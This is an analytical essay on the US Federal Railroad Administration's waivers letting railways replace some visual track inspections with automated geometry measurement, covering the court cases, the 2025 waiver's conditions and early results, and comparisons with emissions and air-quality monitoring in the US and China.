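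The FRA used a different power for this test from the one it later used for waivers. The power it used here lets it temporarily suspend a rule if the suspension is necessary for a test, is no broader than the test needs, and comes with conditions sufficient to assure safety. In *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), BMWED, the track workers' union, argued that the agency hadn't adequately explained why the BNSF test made the suspension necessary or how its conditions would assure safety. The court partly suspended the programme in May 2019 while it considered the case, but ruled for the FRA that October.

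The FRA argued that it could not test a new mix of human and automated inspections while the old schedule continued. The union's witnesses testified that only people can spot some defects. The agency replied that most of the defects they named also change the track geometry, which machines detect, and that the remaining human inspections would catch the others in time. The D.C. Circuit found this explanation reasonable, but the judges were only checking whether the agency had explained its decision and answered the objections. They didn't decide whether the remaining inspections would catch the other defects in time, which the trial was meant to establish.

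In July 2020 BNSF asked to extend the arrangement gradually across its whole network. In January 2021 the FRA agreed only for the Powder River territory and the 4,635-mile Southern Transcon route between Chicago and Los Angeles, because weather, geography and operations vary widely across the BNSF system. It said BNSF could petition to include other territories if the programme worked on these. Five months later BNSF petitioned to add another 4,717 miles, most of them on its northern route between Chicago and Seattle.

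The FRA refused BNSF's request in March 2022, saying that its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which brings together railways, unions and other interested groups, was working on a recommendation for the whole industry. It also turned down a waiver for Norfolk Southern that year, and by December 2025 it hadn't ruled on that railway's request to reconsider. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* accused the agency of bowing to organised labour and missing its own deadlines.

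### BNSF in court

BNSF challenged the refusal in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won twice. In the first ruling, Judge Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, wrote that the FRA had "barely articulated any basis at all" for refusing. The court vacated the refusal and gave the FRA 100 days to decide again. Smith also wrote that the existing waiver seemed to be "an unqualified success", because defect rates had fallen, fewer employees were on the track and trains were running more efficiently. He cited the 200-to-1 ratio as the FRA's own finding.

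In May 2023, members of the House Transportation Committee (2023) wrote to the FRA, urging it to grant BNSF's request. The agency refused again in June with a much longer explanation, and in June 2024 the same panel rejected the entire explanation.

The FRA had told BNSF that it hadn't shown that a wider waiver would "improve" railroad safety, and much of the dispute was about that word. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) wrote that the statute requires a waiver only to be "consistent with" safety, so the agency had applied the wrong test. But he accepted the FRA's view that the comparison should be between machines with a full schedule of visits and machines with fewer visits.

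The FRA had also listed conditions that the machines can't detect directly, including poor drainage, bad ties and defective joint bars (which bolt two lengths of rail together). The court objected that the agency had considered the same weaknesses in January 2021, granted the waiver anyway, and never explained why it now gave them more weight. It didn't find that the list was wrong. An agency may change its mind, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons. The court also rejected the argument for waiting on the advisory committee, because the committee had already been at work when the FRA granted the earlier waiver and had given up by the time of the ruling.

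The court ordered the FRA to expand the waiver instead of sending the case back for a third decision. Smith read the 2021 letter as a promise because the FRA had set conditions that, "if met, will allow BNSF to expand implementation". Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order. In his view, the letter only allowed BNSF to ask again, and the FRA had yet to make findings about weather on the northern route or harms that might take years to appear.

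Graves also made the most important point about the evidence when he accepted the FRA's argument that it couldn't fully evaluate the waiver because BNSF hadn't cut visits as far as the waiver allowed. The majority treated the waiver's success as established, writing that the agency didn't seem to dispute that BNSF had met the conditions. Smith was right that the FRA had explained its refusal badly, which was legally enough to overturn it, but Graves had the better view of what the record proved.

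Neither judge defined "consistent with railroad safety". Four months later the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) proposed a definition. Operations under a waiver would have to be "at least as safe as or safer than the status quo", and the petitioner would have to document this with analysis. The agency said it expected that petitions to cut required visual inspections would generally fail unless the new technology made up for the lost safety. The petitioner would also have to explain why it needed to cut inspections, since it could usually add the technology without cutting them.

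This proposal would have avoided the mistake the court identified, because a railway wouldn't have had to show an improvement, and it would have brought the railway test close to the one for mines. The agency withdrew it about two months later, on 31 December 2024, before the comment period had closed, in a short notice that cited limited resources and its existing guidance (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). The FRA still hasn't defined whether a small loss of safety can be "consistent with" safety.

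### What the trials had shown

Meanwhile the advisory committee's track working group met 11 times to review the test programmes. In October 2023 the FRA presented its analysis of data from those programmes and from BNSF's waiver. The working group then concluded that it could not reach consensus, and the task closed in March 2024 without a recommendation.

The Federal Railroad Administration said in its letter granting the December 2025 waiver that the programmes had demonstrated potential safety benefits from unmanned geometry equipment. It said a fuller assessment would need wider use of the equipment and more study of how railways responded to its data. The agency didn't claim the trials had shown that fewer human inspections were safe. The trials could hardly have shown this, because each programme used slightly different inspection frequencies and several railways had kept to the legal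 minimum throughout, although the FRA had told the court in 2019 that the tests couldn't work unless railways stopped following the old schedule.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) ended the remaining test programmes after the 2022 refusals, so the industry's next request rested largely on evidence that hadn't settled the question. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads requested a waiver for all its members. According to the FRA's *Notice of Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2025), the association said the waiver would lead to earlier detection and repair of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors, more efficient operations and data for future rules.

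The FRA received 34 comments over 60 days. Railways and several advocacy groups cited the drop in geometry defects during the trials and argued that inspectors could spend more time in high-risk places. Unions, elected officials, state rail safety managers and a passengers' association said that machines can't detect many kinds of defect, and objected to the time the petition would allow for dealing with defects the machines did find. The unions submitted statements from working inspectors, who stressed how much experience matters at switches. Two commenters asked for a public hearing. The FRA declined, saying it already had extensive information, although the statute provides for an opportunity for oral presentation.

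The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) decided in just over seven months and gave the railways part of what they wanted. It allowed weekly visits, half the usual minimum, because that had been the most common frequency in the test programmes. It refused to allow two visits a month until more railways had tried the weekly schedule. The FRA wrote that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions" about the three benefits the association claimed. Railways may use the waiver whether or not they collect that data.

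The agency therefore granted the waiver partly to find out whether the case for it was true. This has a reasonable defence, since nobody can observe the effect of fewer visits without reducing them, and a weekly visit with a monthly machine run is a cautious start. But the petitioner was supposed to carry the burden of proof, and the FRA already had a power designed for experiments, which would have limited the relief to what a test needed. It instead chose a waiver open to every railway in the country, including commuter lines.

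The waiver is also a weak experiment. Each railway chooses which lines to include and then reports how their condition has changed since just before the waiver began. If the track improves, the cause could be the machines, extra maintenance or a mild winter. The FRA could have required each railway to pair similar lines, run the machines monthly on both, and choose at random which line in each pair would lose half its human inspections. Independent inspectors could then have walked both lines and counted the loose fastenings and bad ties.

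## How is a waiver written so that it can be checked and withdrawn?

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted the 2025 waiver partly to find out whether fewer visits were safe, so the conditions have to limit the harm if fewer visits turn out to be unsafe. In its letter of 5 December 2025, the FRA set 14 conditions. Twelve bind every railway that uses the waiver, and the other two apply only to railways that volunteer to collect data on the benefits the industry claimed. Nearly every condition guards against a particular failure. Several do this well, but others leave gaps that a railway could use without breaking any rule.

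### What the industry asked for and what it got

The railways had drafted their own conditions in the Association of American Railroads' *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025). The FRA kept most of the structure and tightened most of the numbers. In the table, "serious defect" means a multiclass drop.

| Term | Requested, April 2025 | Granted, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections (the rule requires two a week) | Two a month | One a week |
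| Travelling along each main track itself | Once a month | Once every two weeks, as before |
| Machine runs | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Ceiling on geometry defects | 4.0 per 100 miles tested | 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
| Ceiling on serious defects | 0.2 per 100 miles tested | 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| Return to the old schedule | After two months in a row above a ceiling | From the next inspection week |
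| Missed machine run | Old schedule returns on that stretch | Railway reports the gap |
| Time to act on a serious defect | 48 hours from the run | At once, after a person validates the data |
| Time to act on other defects | 72 hours from the run | 24 hours after a person validates the data |
| Measuring vehicles | Some lighter than the existing standard allows | Existing standard |
| Records | Kept for a year, shown on request | Monthly and annual reports to the FRA |
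| Who may use it | The association's members | Any railway, including commuter lines |
| Length | At least five years | Five years, with powers to pause or rescind |

The association's draft was stricter about missed runs than the conditions the FRA adopted. Under the draft, a railway that failed to run the machine over a stretch of track would have had to go back to two visits a week there until the next run. None of the FRA's 14 conditions requires this. Instead, the railway must list the stretch in a monthly report and note anything it did to reduce the risk. Skipping the run still breaches the condition that requires it, so the FRA could act, but only if someone at the agency notices.

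The request for lighter vehicles is hard to reconcile with the railways' argument that a machine detects bad ties indirectly, through the movement of the rail under a train. A light vehicle pushes the rail less, so it would show less of that movement. The association replied that the FRA had approved such vehicles during the trials and that they had worked.

### Before a railway drops its first visit

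A railway must notify the FRA at least 30 days before it starts using the waiver. The notice lists the lines, their traffic and track charts, the measuring equipment, and every human and machine inspection record from the month before. Those records are a baseline for judging whether the track later gets better or worse. The railway must also keep the same lines under the waiver for a year, so it cannot drop a line because its results look bad.

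The FRA doesn't have to approve the notice. Unless the agency steps in, the waiver takes effect on the date the railway proposes, even if the notice is incomplete. The union BMWED says this happened in the spring of 2026, when Union Pacific and BNSF left out the underlying measurements. It also says the machine had not fully covered any of Union Pacific's groups of lines in the baseline month. Both railways cut visits anyway. The FRA asked for "all TGMS inspection records", which a railway could read as meaning its reports and not the raw data. Requiring the agency to confirm that each notice was complete before the start date would have settled whether the raw data had to be included.

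One month is also a short baseline, because track moves with frost, heat and rain. The association cited seasonal effects as a reason not to set the ceiling on serious defects too low. CSX, a large freight railway in the eastern United States, filed data for April. Comparing April with the following January would mix the effects of fewer visits and winter.

Before the start date, the railway must train its track inspectors, their supervisors and anyone else the change affects. It must also train people who later transfer onto the lines. This helps keep inspectors from assuming that the machine covers something it doesn't. The FRA set no minimum training hours and required no test. In February 2026, union officers at BNSF asked the company for a written plan and a guarantee that no line would switch before its staff had finished training (BMWED, 2026). BNSF was still working under its older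 waiver, which it had petitioned in July 2025 to extend (Federal Register, 2025).

### From a machine reading to a repair

At least once a month, the railway must run the machine over every main track and siding on the lines it has listed. The FRA exempted crossovers, the short connecting tracks that let a train move from one main track to another, and the diverging routes at turnouts. No machine therefore has to measure these places, even though inspectors pass them half as often. The association replies that its proposal left the separate inspections on foot unchanged.

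The weekly visit is meant to catch the other conditions that a geometry system can't detect. The association had argued that two visits a month would be enough because such conditions develop slowly. A rotting tie does, but a washout can open overnight. The FRA also kept the rule that someone must travel along each main track itself every two weeks. At other times, an inspector can check a track from a vehicle on a neighbouring one, but will see less of it.

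A qualified person must then review the machine's data. The FRA treats every reading outside the limits as a defect unless that review shows it to be an error, so a railway can't lower its count by leaving doubtful readings unresolved. Somebody must also measure each defect on the ground and report the measurement. CSX officials said that inspectors sent to verify the machine's findings could not find 33% of them, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). Some of those were presumably false alarms. Others may have been real faults that showed only under the weight of the measuring vehicle, so a person with a gauge could not detect them after it had passed.

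After the review, the railway must protect a serious defect at once and any other within 24 hours. Protecting a defect means repairing it, slowing trains over it or closing the track. The association wanted limits of 48 and 72 hours, counted from when the machine passed over the track, whereas the FRA's limits start only when a person has validated the data. If the review takes two days, the two versions allow the same time for both kinds of defect. If it takes longer, the FRA's version allows more time.

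The FRA told railways to review the data "promptly and without unreasonable delay" but set no limit in hours. It does require them to calculate their defect rates by the Saturday after each run, which they can't do without reviewing the data, so the review should take no more than about a week. A railway that took that long could leave trains running at full speed over a serious defect for six days. The Association of American Railroads noted in its petition that the FRA's own contractor routinely takes more than 48 hours just to send a first notification. But the FRA said it had seen no trouble with BNSF's response times under the older waiver, which used the same deadlines.

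The monthly report has no required field for the time between a run and its review, so the delay won't show up there. Requiring review within, say, 24 hours of the run would have fixed this.

### The automatic return to the old schedule

The most important protection is a reversion trigger, a limit that automatically restores the original inspection duty when a railway exceeds it. If the machine finds more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 serious ones, the railway must return to two visits a week from the following Sunday until both rates are back under the limits.

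The association wanted a railway to lose the relief only after its rate exceeded the ceiling two months in a row. It argued that a railway might repair the track late in the first month, after the machine had passed, and deserved a chance to show the improvement. The FRA answered that a rate above the ceiling already means the railway isn't maintaining the track properly. This seems right, since the railway only has to return to the inspection schedule that every railway followed before. If it repairs its track, it can run the machine again and get the relief back within a week or so.

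A trigger written in advance also spares the agency a dispute. When the FRA refused to widen BNSF's older waiver, it had to justify the refusal in court and lost twice. With a trigger, the railway calculates its own rate and changes its own schedule, so the FRA doesn't have to decide anything. The weakness is that the railway doing the calculation loses money if the rate crosses the limit.

#### Where the numbers came from

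The ceilings copy those in BNSF's older waiver. According to the association, the industry average before the trials was 5.91 defects per 100 miles. The lines in the trials started at 3.08 and averaged 0.24 over the life of the programmes. A ceiling of 2.0 is therefore strict for an average line, but the defect rate on a line that performs like the trial lines could rise to about eight times its usual level before reaching the ceiling. CSX's April figures, 60 defects in 26,730 miles tested, give a rate of 0.22, so it started at about a ninth of the ceiling.

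The FRA could have added a trigger tied to each railway's own baseline, such as a doubling of its rate. It did ask for an annual comparison with conditions before the waiver, but a bad result has no automatic consequence.

The rate also depends on how often the machine runs, as BNSF's North Dakota figures suggested. Suppose 100 miles of track develop five new defects a month. A railway that tests the track once that month finds 5.0 defects per 100 miles tested and loses the relief. A railway that tests it six times and repairs each defect promptly finds the same five defects over 600 miles, a rate of 0.8, and keeps the relief. Some of that difference is deserved, because frequent testing means each defect lasts days instead of weeks, but the track deteriorates just as fast either way. CSX tested 26,730 miles in April, about six passes over the 4,516 miles of track in its notice, so the 2.0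 ceiling is much looser for CSX than for a railway that runs the machine once a month.

#### Slow orders

A railway could also lower its defect rate without repairing the track. Geometry limits loosen as the permitted speed falls, so a reading that counts as a defect at 60 miles an hour may be acceptable at 40. If managers put a temporary speed limit, called a slow order, on a whole line the day before the machine came and lifted it the day after, many readings would no longer count as defects. The FRA forbids this as data manipulation. It allows slow orders before a run, and encourages them where the track's condition is in doubt, but the railway must keep the order in place until it has made the repair.

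Enforcement depends on records. A railway must keep a record of the maintenance that justified lifting a slow order, but it has to produce that record only if the FRA asks. Defect reports must show any earlier slow order at the site of a defect, but they don't show the places that matter here, where a slow order kept a reading from counting as a defect.

#### What the trigger can't measure

Both ceilings count only geometry defects, so loose bolts and rotten ties that go unfound won't trigger either one by themselves. Adding a ceiling on the defects that people find would backfire, because a railway could meet it by looking less carefully. The geometry ceilings avoid that problem because the machine measures every foot of track, whether or not the railway wants to find defects.

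A better trigger for the other defects would rely on independent inspectors. If federal inspectors walked a random sample of waiver track and found more than a set number of defects that the railway had missed, the old schedule could return. The FRA has kept the discretion to pause the waiver where its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railway's, but it set no threshold.

### Pooling good lines with bad ones

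A railway proposes how to group its lines, and the ceilings apply to each group as a whole rather than to each line. Suppose the machine finds 5 defects in 1,000 miles on line A and 15 in 250 miles on line B. Line A has a rate of 0.5 defects per 100 miles, and line B has a rate of 6.0, three times the ceiling of 2.0. Pooled, they have 20 defects in 1,250 miles, a rate of 1.6, so both lines keep the lighter schedule. Line B could reach 20 defects, a rate of 8.0, and the group would still pass.

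Pooling can also hurt the better line. With 10 defects on A and 20 on B, the group's rate is 2.4 and both lines go back to two visits a week, although A's own rate is only 1.0. The railway can avoid this by running the machine over line A again. If nothing new turns up, the month's figures become 30 defects in 2,250 miles, a rate of 1.3, and the group passes even though line B hasn't changed. The FRA bans artificial manipulation of the data, but it would struggle to apply that ban here because it wants railways to run extra tests.

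Grouping affects only the inspection schedule, so the railway still has to act on each defect on line B within the usual time. But line B loses its second weekly visit, although it is the line where the evidence most strongly suggests one is needed.

Allowing groups makes sense because a single defect can change the rate a lot when few miles are tested. On a 40-mile branch that the machine tests once, one defect gives a rate of 2.5 per 100 miles. The ceiling on serious defects is stricter, since the machine must test at least 1,000 miles of a group's track in a month for the group to pass with one serious defect. The table shows how differently the same ceilings work for three railways, using the mileages and groupings that BMWED took from their notices. The last two columns assume groups of equal size and one machine run a month.

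| Railway | Start in 2026 | Track miles | Groups | Geometry defects allowed per group | Serious defects allowed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | 2,198 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| BNSF | 5 April (south), 5 July (north) | 23,933 | 2 | 239 | 11 |
| CSX | 1 July | 4,516 | 1 | 90 | 4 |

Union Pacific chose small groups, so it faces by far the strictest test. Even if its true rate of serious defects were half the ceiling, there would be about a two-in-three chance in any month that at least one of its ten groups had a serious defect and lost the relief. Chance hardly affects the results for BNSF and CSX, but a single bad line may not push their averages over the ceiling. CSX put 40 subdivisions, its administrative sections of line, into one group. At April's mileage, the group could have had 534 defects and passed. If 39 subdivisions had stayed at April's rate, the last one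 could have had about 475 defects, or roughly 70 per 100 miles, and CSX would have kept the relief everywhere.

No railway would let a line get that bad, and the FRA would see the problem developing. Every defect report gives the subdivision and milepost, so the agency can work out each line's rate. But it would then have to decide to intervene, and a trigger was meant to make that decision unnecessary. A second, looser ceiling for any single line with a few hundred miles of testing would have kept the benefit of pooling without hiding the worst lines. BMWED objects to the grouping at both Union Pacific and BNSF, but its objection is much stronger against BNSF.

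### Reports, back-checks and the power to stop

A railway must report its defect rates, every inspection, every defect and every missed stretch of track within five days of the end of each month, in a format the FRA can search, such as a spreadsheet. It should give the reason for each inspector's visit, such as a regular inspection or an extra one in hot weather. Otherwise, many extra visits in a hot summer would make it look as though the railway had hardly cut its schedule.

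The reasons also help with a mismatch in how the FRA checks the ceilings. Railways decide each week whether they may keep the lighter schedule, but the agency reviews a monthly average. Suppose a group has 10 defects in 200 miles in the first week and 6 in 800 miles over the rest of the month. The monthly rate is 1.6 defects per 100 miles, which passes, even though the first week's rate of 5.0 should have brought back the second visit. The log of visits would show whether the railway restored that visit.

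Railways must tell the FRA of any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however little damage it caused, and later report the cause if the track was at fault. They therefore can't leave out small derailments, which are much more common than disasters and so give earlier warning. A railway can't count back-check runs by the FRA's own measuring cars towards its monthly testing requirement. But the FRA doesn't have to make these runs, and it set no limit on how large a discrepancy is acceptable.

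The two optional conditions cover the benefits that the association promised, and the Federal Railroad Administration wanted measures that could show whether those benefits occurred. For instance, a fall in injuries to train crews would not count as evidence that fewer inspections protect inspectors. BMWED says CSX declined to take part. If other railways do the same, the industry will have obtained its waiver on the basis of claims that it never has to test.

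The waiver expires on 5 December 2030. To extend it, the association must apply at least six months earlier and show that it complied with the conditions. If nobody acts, the old schedule returns, so the railways have to make the case for keeping the waiver. The Long Island Rail Road's waiver, by contrast, has no expiry date.

The FRA may also modify or rescind the waiver before then in response to new safety information or a breach. It may pause the waiver for one railway even if that railway has met every condition, for example after derailments caused by the track or if the machines prove inadequate. The agency had good reason to write this down, because a court had read its 2021 letter to BNSF as a promise. In the new letter, the FRA commits only to evaluating the results after a year and considering whether to allow even fewer visits. A railway could challenge a pause in court, and the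 FRA would have to give reasons, but the railway couldn't easily argue that the FRA had broken a promise.

### The first months of use

Union Pacific and BNSF began using the waiver in the spring of 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August, according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the waiver. Union Pacific, BNSF and CSX together listed about 30,600 miles of track. BMWED puts the total from July at nearly a third of all the track that the largest US railways operate.

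A railroad can start under the waiver without using it to cut visits. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it still had not cut visits around Altoona as of October 2026, so its monthly reports should show no reduction there.

The fullest public account of the first monthly reports comes from the union BMWED, which is campaigning to end the waiver. In its June 2026 letter, the union said that BNSF had reported more than 1,000 miles that the machine had not tested, and that Union Pacific had reported more than 100. For Union Pacific, that is about 5% of the track under the waiver. The union also said that three of Union Pacific's groups, Routes 2, 4 and 6, had exceeded the ceiling on serious defects in the first month. It counted three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month, and said that BNSF had sent no derailment data.

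The untested miles are the most worrying of these, because the railways offered the monthly run in place of the second visit. BMWED says the FRA had to monitor both railways to make sure they didn't cut visits on stretches the machine had missed. The association's automatic rule for missed runs would have dealt with this directly.

We can learn less from the three breaches, because Union Pacific's groups are so small that one serious defect in each would be enough to cause a breach if the machine ran only once. The breaches would also show that the trigger works if the three routes went back to two visits a week, but neither the union nor the company has said publicly whether they did. BNSF and CSX have such large groups that they may never have a breach to report.

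Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (September 2026) reports no derailments caused by the track on its waiver lines since the waiver began. This doesn't contradict the union's count, which covered derailments from every cause, presumably including faulty wheels and human error. But it isn't strong evidence of safety, because zero such derailments in a little over five months is compatible with a true rate of six or seven a year.

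The company also says that it inspects more often than the waiver requires, and that its inspections covered over 29,000 track miles in June, up from just over 17,000 in March. If human inspectors covered all of those miles, and all were on the waiver lines, they went over the track about three times a week in June, more than the old rule required. That seems to conflict with BMWED's statement that it had confirmation of a cut to one visit a week. The mileage figure may include machine runs or other lines. If it doesn't, Union Pacific achieved its clean record with more visits, so the record can't show that fewer are safe.

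Union Pacific adds that 96% of the defects its inspectors found on these lines could wait for routine maintenance. This is a fair reply to the union's habit of comparing raw counts, but the other 4% could not wait.

The FRA promised to publish the monthly reports with its own analysis, which would settle several of these disputes. Neither that analysis nor a first-year evaluation appears to be public, though it may be too early for a useful evaluation. By 5 December 2026, a year after the letter, Union Pacific had operated under the waiver for about eight months and CSX for five, and neither had been through a winter on the lighter schedule. If the agency decides on further cuts at that point, its only data from winter, when rails break most often, will be what BNSF collected under its older waiver.

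Congress could end the arrangement first. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require two visual inspections a week on main lines in the middle speed classes and above. It would also require railways to deal with a defect as soon as any method detects it, which would remove the delay while someone reviews the data. A House committee approved the amendment in May 2026, according to BMWED, though that alone doesn't make it law.

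The amendment goes much further on future waivers, replacing a vague standard with a strict one. The Secretary of Transportation could not waive any federal railway safety rule unless the alternative method detects every condition that the rules treat as unsafe. No geometry system could meet that standard, and neither could a track inspector, who can't see a crack inside a rail.

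## What happened where monitoring has already replaced visits?

The railway waiver is too recent to show whether fewer visits have made track less safe. Power stations, fishing boats and nuclear plants have relied on instruments for much longer. The people those instruments monitor have often had a reason to want a good reading, as a railway does when it runs its own geometry car.

### Smokestacks in the United States

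Before the 1990s, American regulators mostly learned what came out of a power station's chimney from occasional tests. A team put a probe into the gas for a few hours, and regulators relied on the result until the next test. In 1990 Congress set up a market in which a power station must hold an allowance, which it can buy or sell, for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. This requires a total for the whole year, which a test lasting a few hours can't supply. Part 75 of title 40 of the federal regulations therefore requires most of these stations to run a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), a set of instruments fixed in the chimney that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Software combines the two into pounds of sulphur dioxide per hour.

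People still come to the stack with probes, but now they do so to test the monitor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) has separate sections on certifying a monitor, testing it against a reference method and correcting its bias. Each day the monitor measures a gas of known concentration. Once or twice a year, a team brings its own equipment, measures the stack gas by the reference method and compares at least nine of its readings with the monitor's.

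The correction for bias only raises readings. If the testers measure an average of 500 parts per million while the monitor reads 480, the plant must multiply its later readings by 1 + 20/480, or about 1.04. A monitor that reads too high gets no reduction, so the plant overstates its emissions until it fixes the instrument. If the monitor fails a test badly enough, its readings no longer count. The plant normally hires the testers, though, so this check isn't fully independent.

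### What a missing hour costs

Monitors break down, and a plant could switch one off when it suited the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* requires the plant to fill each missing hour with a substitute value. The value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, meaning the share of operating hours with valid data.

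If availability is at least 95% and the gap lasts no more than 24 hours, the plant uses the average of the hour before and the hour after. For a longer gap, it uses the 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher. Suppose a plant usually emits 400 pounds an hour and its 90th percentile is 520. For a 30-hour gap, it reports 30 × 520 = 15,600 pounds instead of 12,000. The extra 3,600 pounds uses up 1.8 allowances.

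The same gap in the data costs more at a plant with a less reliable monitor. The hourly values in this table are invented. They assume a steady gas flow because the rule substitutes concentrations.

| Monitor's availability | Substitute value for a 30-hour gap | Pounds per hour | Extra pounds charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 520 | 3,600 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of those hours | 560 | 4,800 |
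| 80% to 90% | Highest of those hours | 700 | 9,000 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | 2,400 | 60,000 |

The 24-hour limit gives the plant a strong reason to repair the monitor within a day. A 24-hour gap adds nothing to this plant's reported emissions, but a 25-hour gap adds 3,000 pounds, because the higher value applies to all 25 hours. Long outages also move a plant into a row of the table with harsher substitution rules. In a year of continuous operation, 438 missing hours, or about 18 days, lower availability to 95%. A plant can avoid these penalties with a certified backup monitor, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires no substitute data for hours that a backup covers.

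A dishonest operator could still gain. Suppose the scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, fails for 30 hours and emissions rise to 2,000 pounds an hour. An operator who switched the monitor off just before the failure would report 520 pounds an hour. If the monitor was still running when the scrubber failed, it would record 2,000 for the hour before the gap. The plant would then have to report the average of that hour and a normal hour afterwards, which is 1,200. The operator therefore gains most by switching the monitor off just before an expected or deliberate failure.

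The railway waiver has no such rule, so untested miles drop out of the defect rate. The Federal Railroad Administration could have copied the smokestack approach and counted each untested mile at a pessimistic defect rate. If BNSF had to assume 10 defects per 100 miles on the 1,000 miles that the union says its machine missed, it would add 100 defects to its total. Over the 23,933 miles in its notice, that is about 0.4 defects per 100 miles, a fifth of the ceiling. The railway could avoid the added defects by running the machine on those miles.

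### When the readings are false

Substitute values discourage missing readings but not false ones. In late 2013, China began requiring 14,410 firms to post hourly readings from their stack monitors online, which made it possible to look for false readings. On 1 July 2014, it tightened the limits for existing coal plants. The sulphur dioxide limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the government's "key regions", the polluted and populous areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

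Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected readings from 256 plants in four provinces and compared them with measurements by a NASA satellite. A satellite can't separate one chimney from its neighbours, so for the comparison they kept the 35 plants that had at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. These are the changes after the deadline:

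| | Stack monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the 200 limit | Down 32.5% | Down 20.8% |
| Key regions, with the 50 limit | Down 50.9% | No change |

The percentages are logarithmic changes, so 50.9% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%. In the regions with the looser limit, the satellite also picked up pollution from other sources, which would explain the smaller fall. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the nearby capacity, both falls were about 27%.

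The key regions look very different, but the sample there is small, with 190 monthly observations, which implies about seven plants. The 95% confidence interval for the satellite estimate runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 20%. If the satellite had detected the same share of the reported fall as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a drop of about 33%, well outside that interval. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although so few plants can't represent a whole country.

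Falsification is the obvious explanation, and Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible. They also suggest that plants may have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor. In that case the readings would be accurate but would understate the plant's total emissions. Manipulation was far from universal. Nearly half of the plants in the key regions were still failing the new limit in June 2016, which they could have avoided by inventing their numbers.

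Gaps in the data also suggest falsification. Karplus and colleagues studied periods, averaging 19 days, when plants had no data and reported trouble with their pollution controls. After these gaps, the plants' reported compliance improved substantially in the key regions but changed little elsewhere, though repairs could produce the same pattern. Under the American rule, a single 19-day gap would push a plant running all year below 95% availability. In China, penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so a manager who expected to exceed it had a reason to falsify data.

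Automation can remove one opportunity to cheat, as China's city air monitors showed. Local governments reported their own air quality until the central government automated the stations, at different times in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after each city's switch. The weather and factory emissions can't have changed in every city on exactly the day it switched, so a sudden jump must come from the measuring or the reporting. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Some of the jump could reflect better instruments rather than more honest reporting. People responded to the new figures by searching online more often for face masks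 and air filters.

Local officials could still interfere with the air entering the monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe workers spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low. In these cases the software correctly recorded what reached the sensor.

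### Pollution on unmonitored days

American regulators have a related problem with monitors that run only on some days. The EPA allows many fine-particle monitoring sites to sample every sixth day, and it has published the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to study pollution on the other five days.

The air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. This average gap is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit and almost vanished when its air had been clean. Sites that measured every day had no gap, and the gap disappeared where a site stopped monitoring. It is hard to think of a cause other than the monitoring schedule that would follow a six-day cycle and end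 when monitoring did.

Zou's evidence doesn't show who cut the pollution. The EPA penalises counties and states, not the factory upwind of the monitor. Records from 346 cities and metropolitan areas show that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. Officials use these warnings to ask people to pollute less, so some of the effect may come from real reductions that officials timed for monitored days. The satellite also measures the whole column of air only once, at about 10:30 in the morning, so its data can't show what happened overnight.

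Measuring every day would prevent this, but it would roughly double the cost. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site costs about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. For roughly 600 sites, the less frequent schedule saves $12 million a year.

The EPA Office of Inspector General has since reached a similar conclusion. Its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that pollution rises when certain sites are offline, and the EPA agreed with its recommendations. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors were down and by 9% at sites that sample every third day. Nearly 36% of the sites that sample less than daily had worse air on average when offline. The 36% figure means little without a test for chance, because random variation alone would make the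 average worse at about half of all sites. E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* reports that the analysis found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any specific site.

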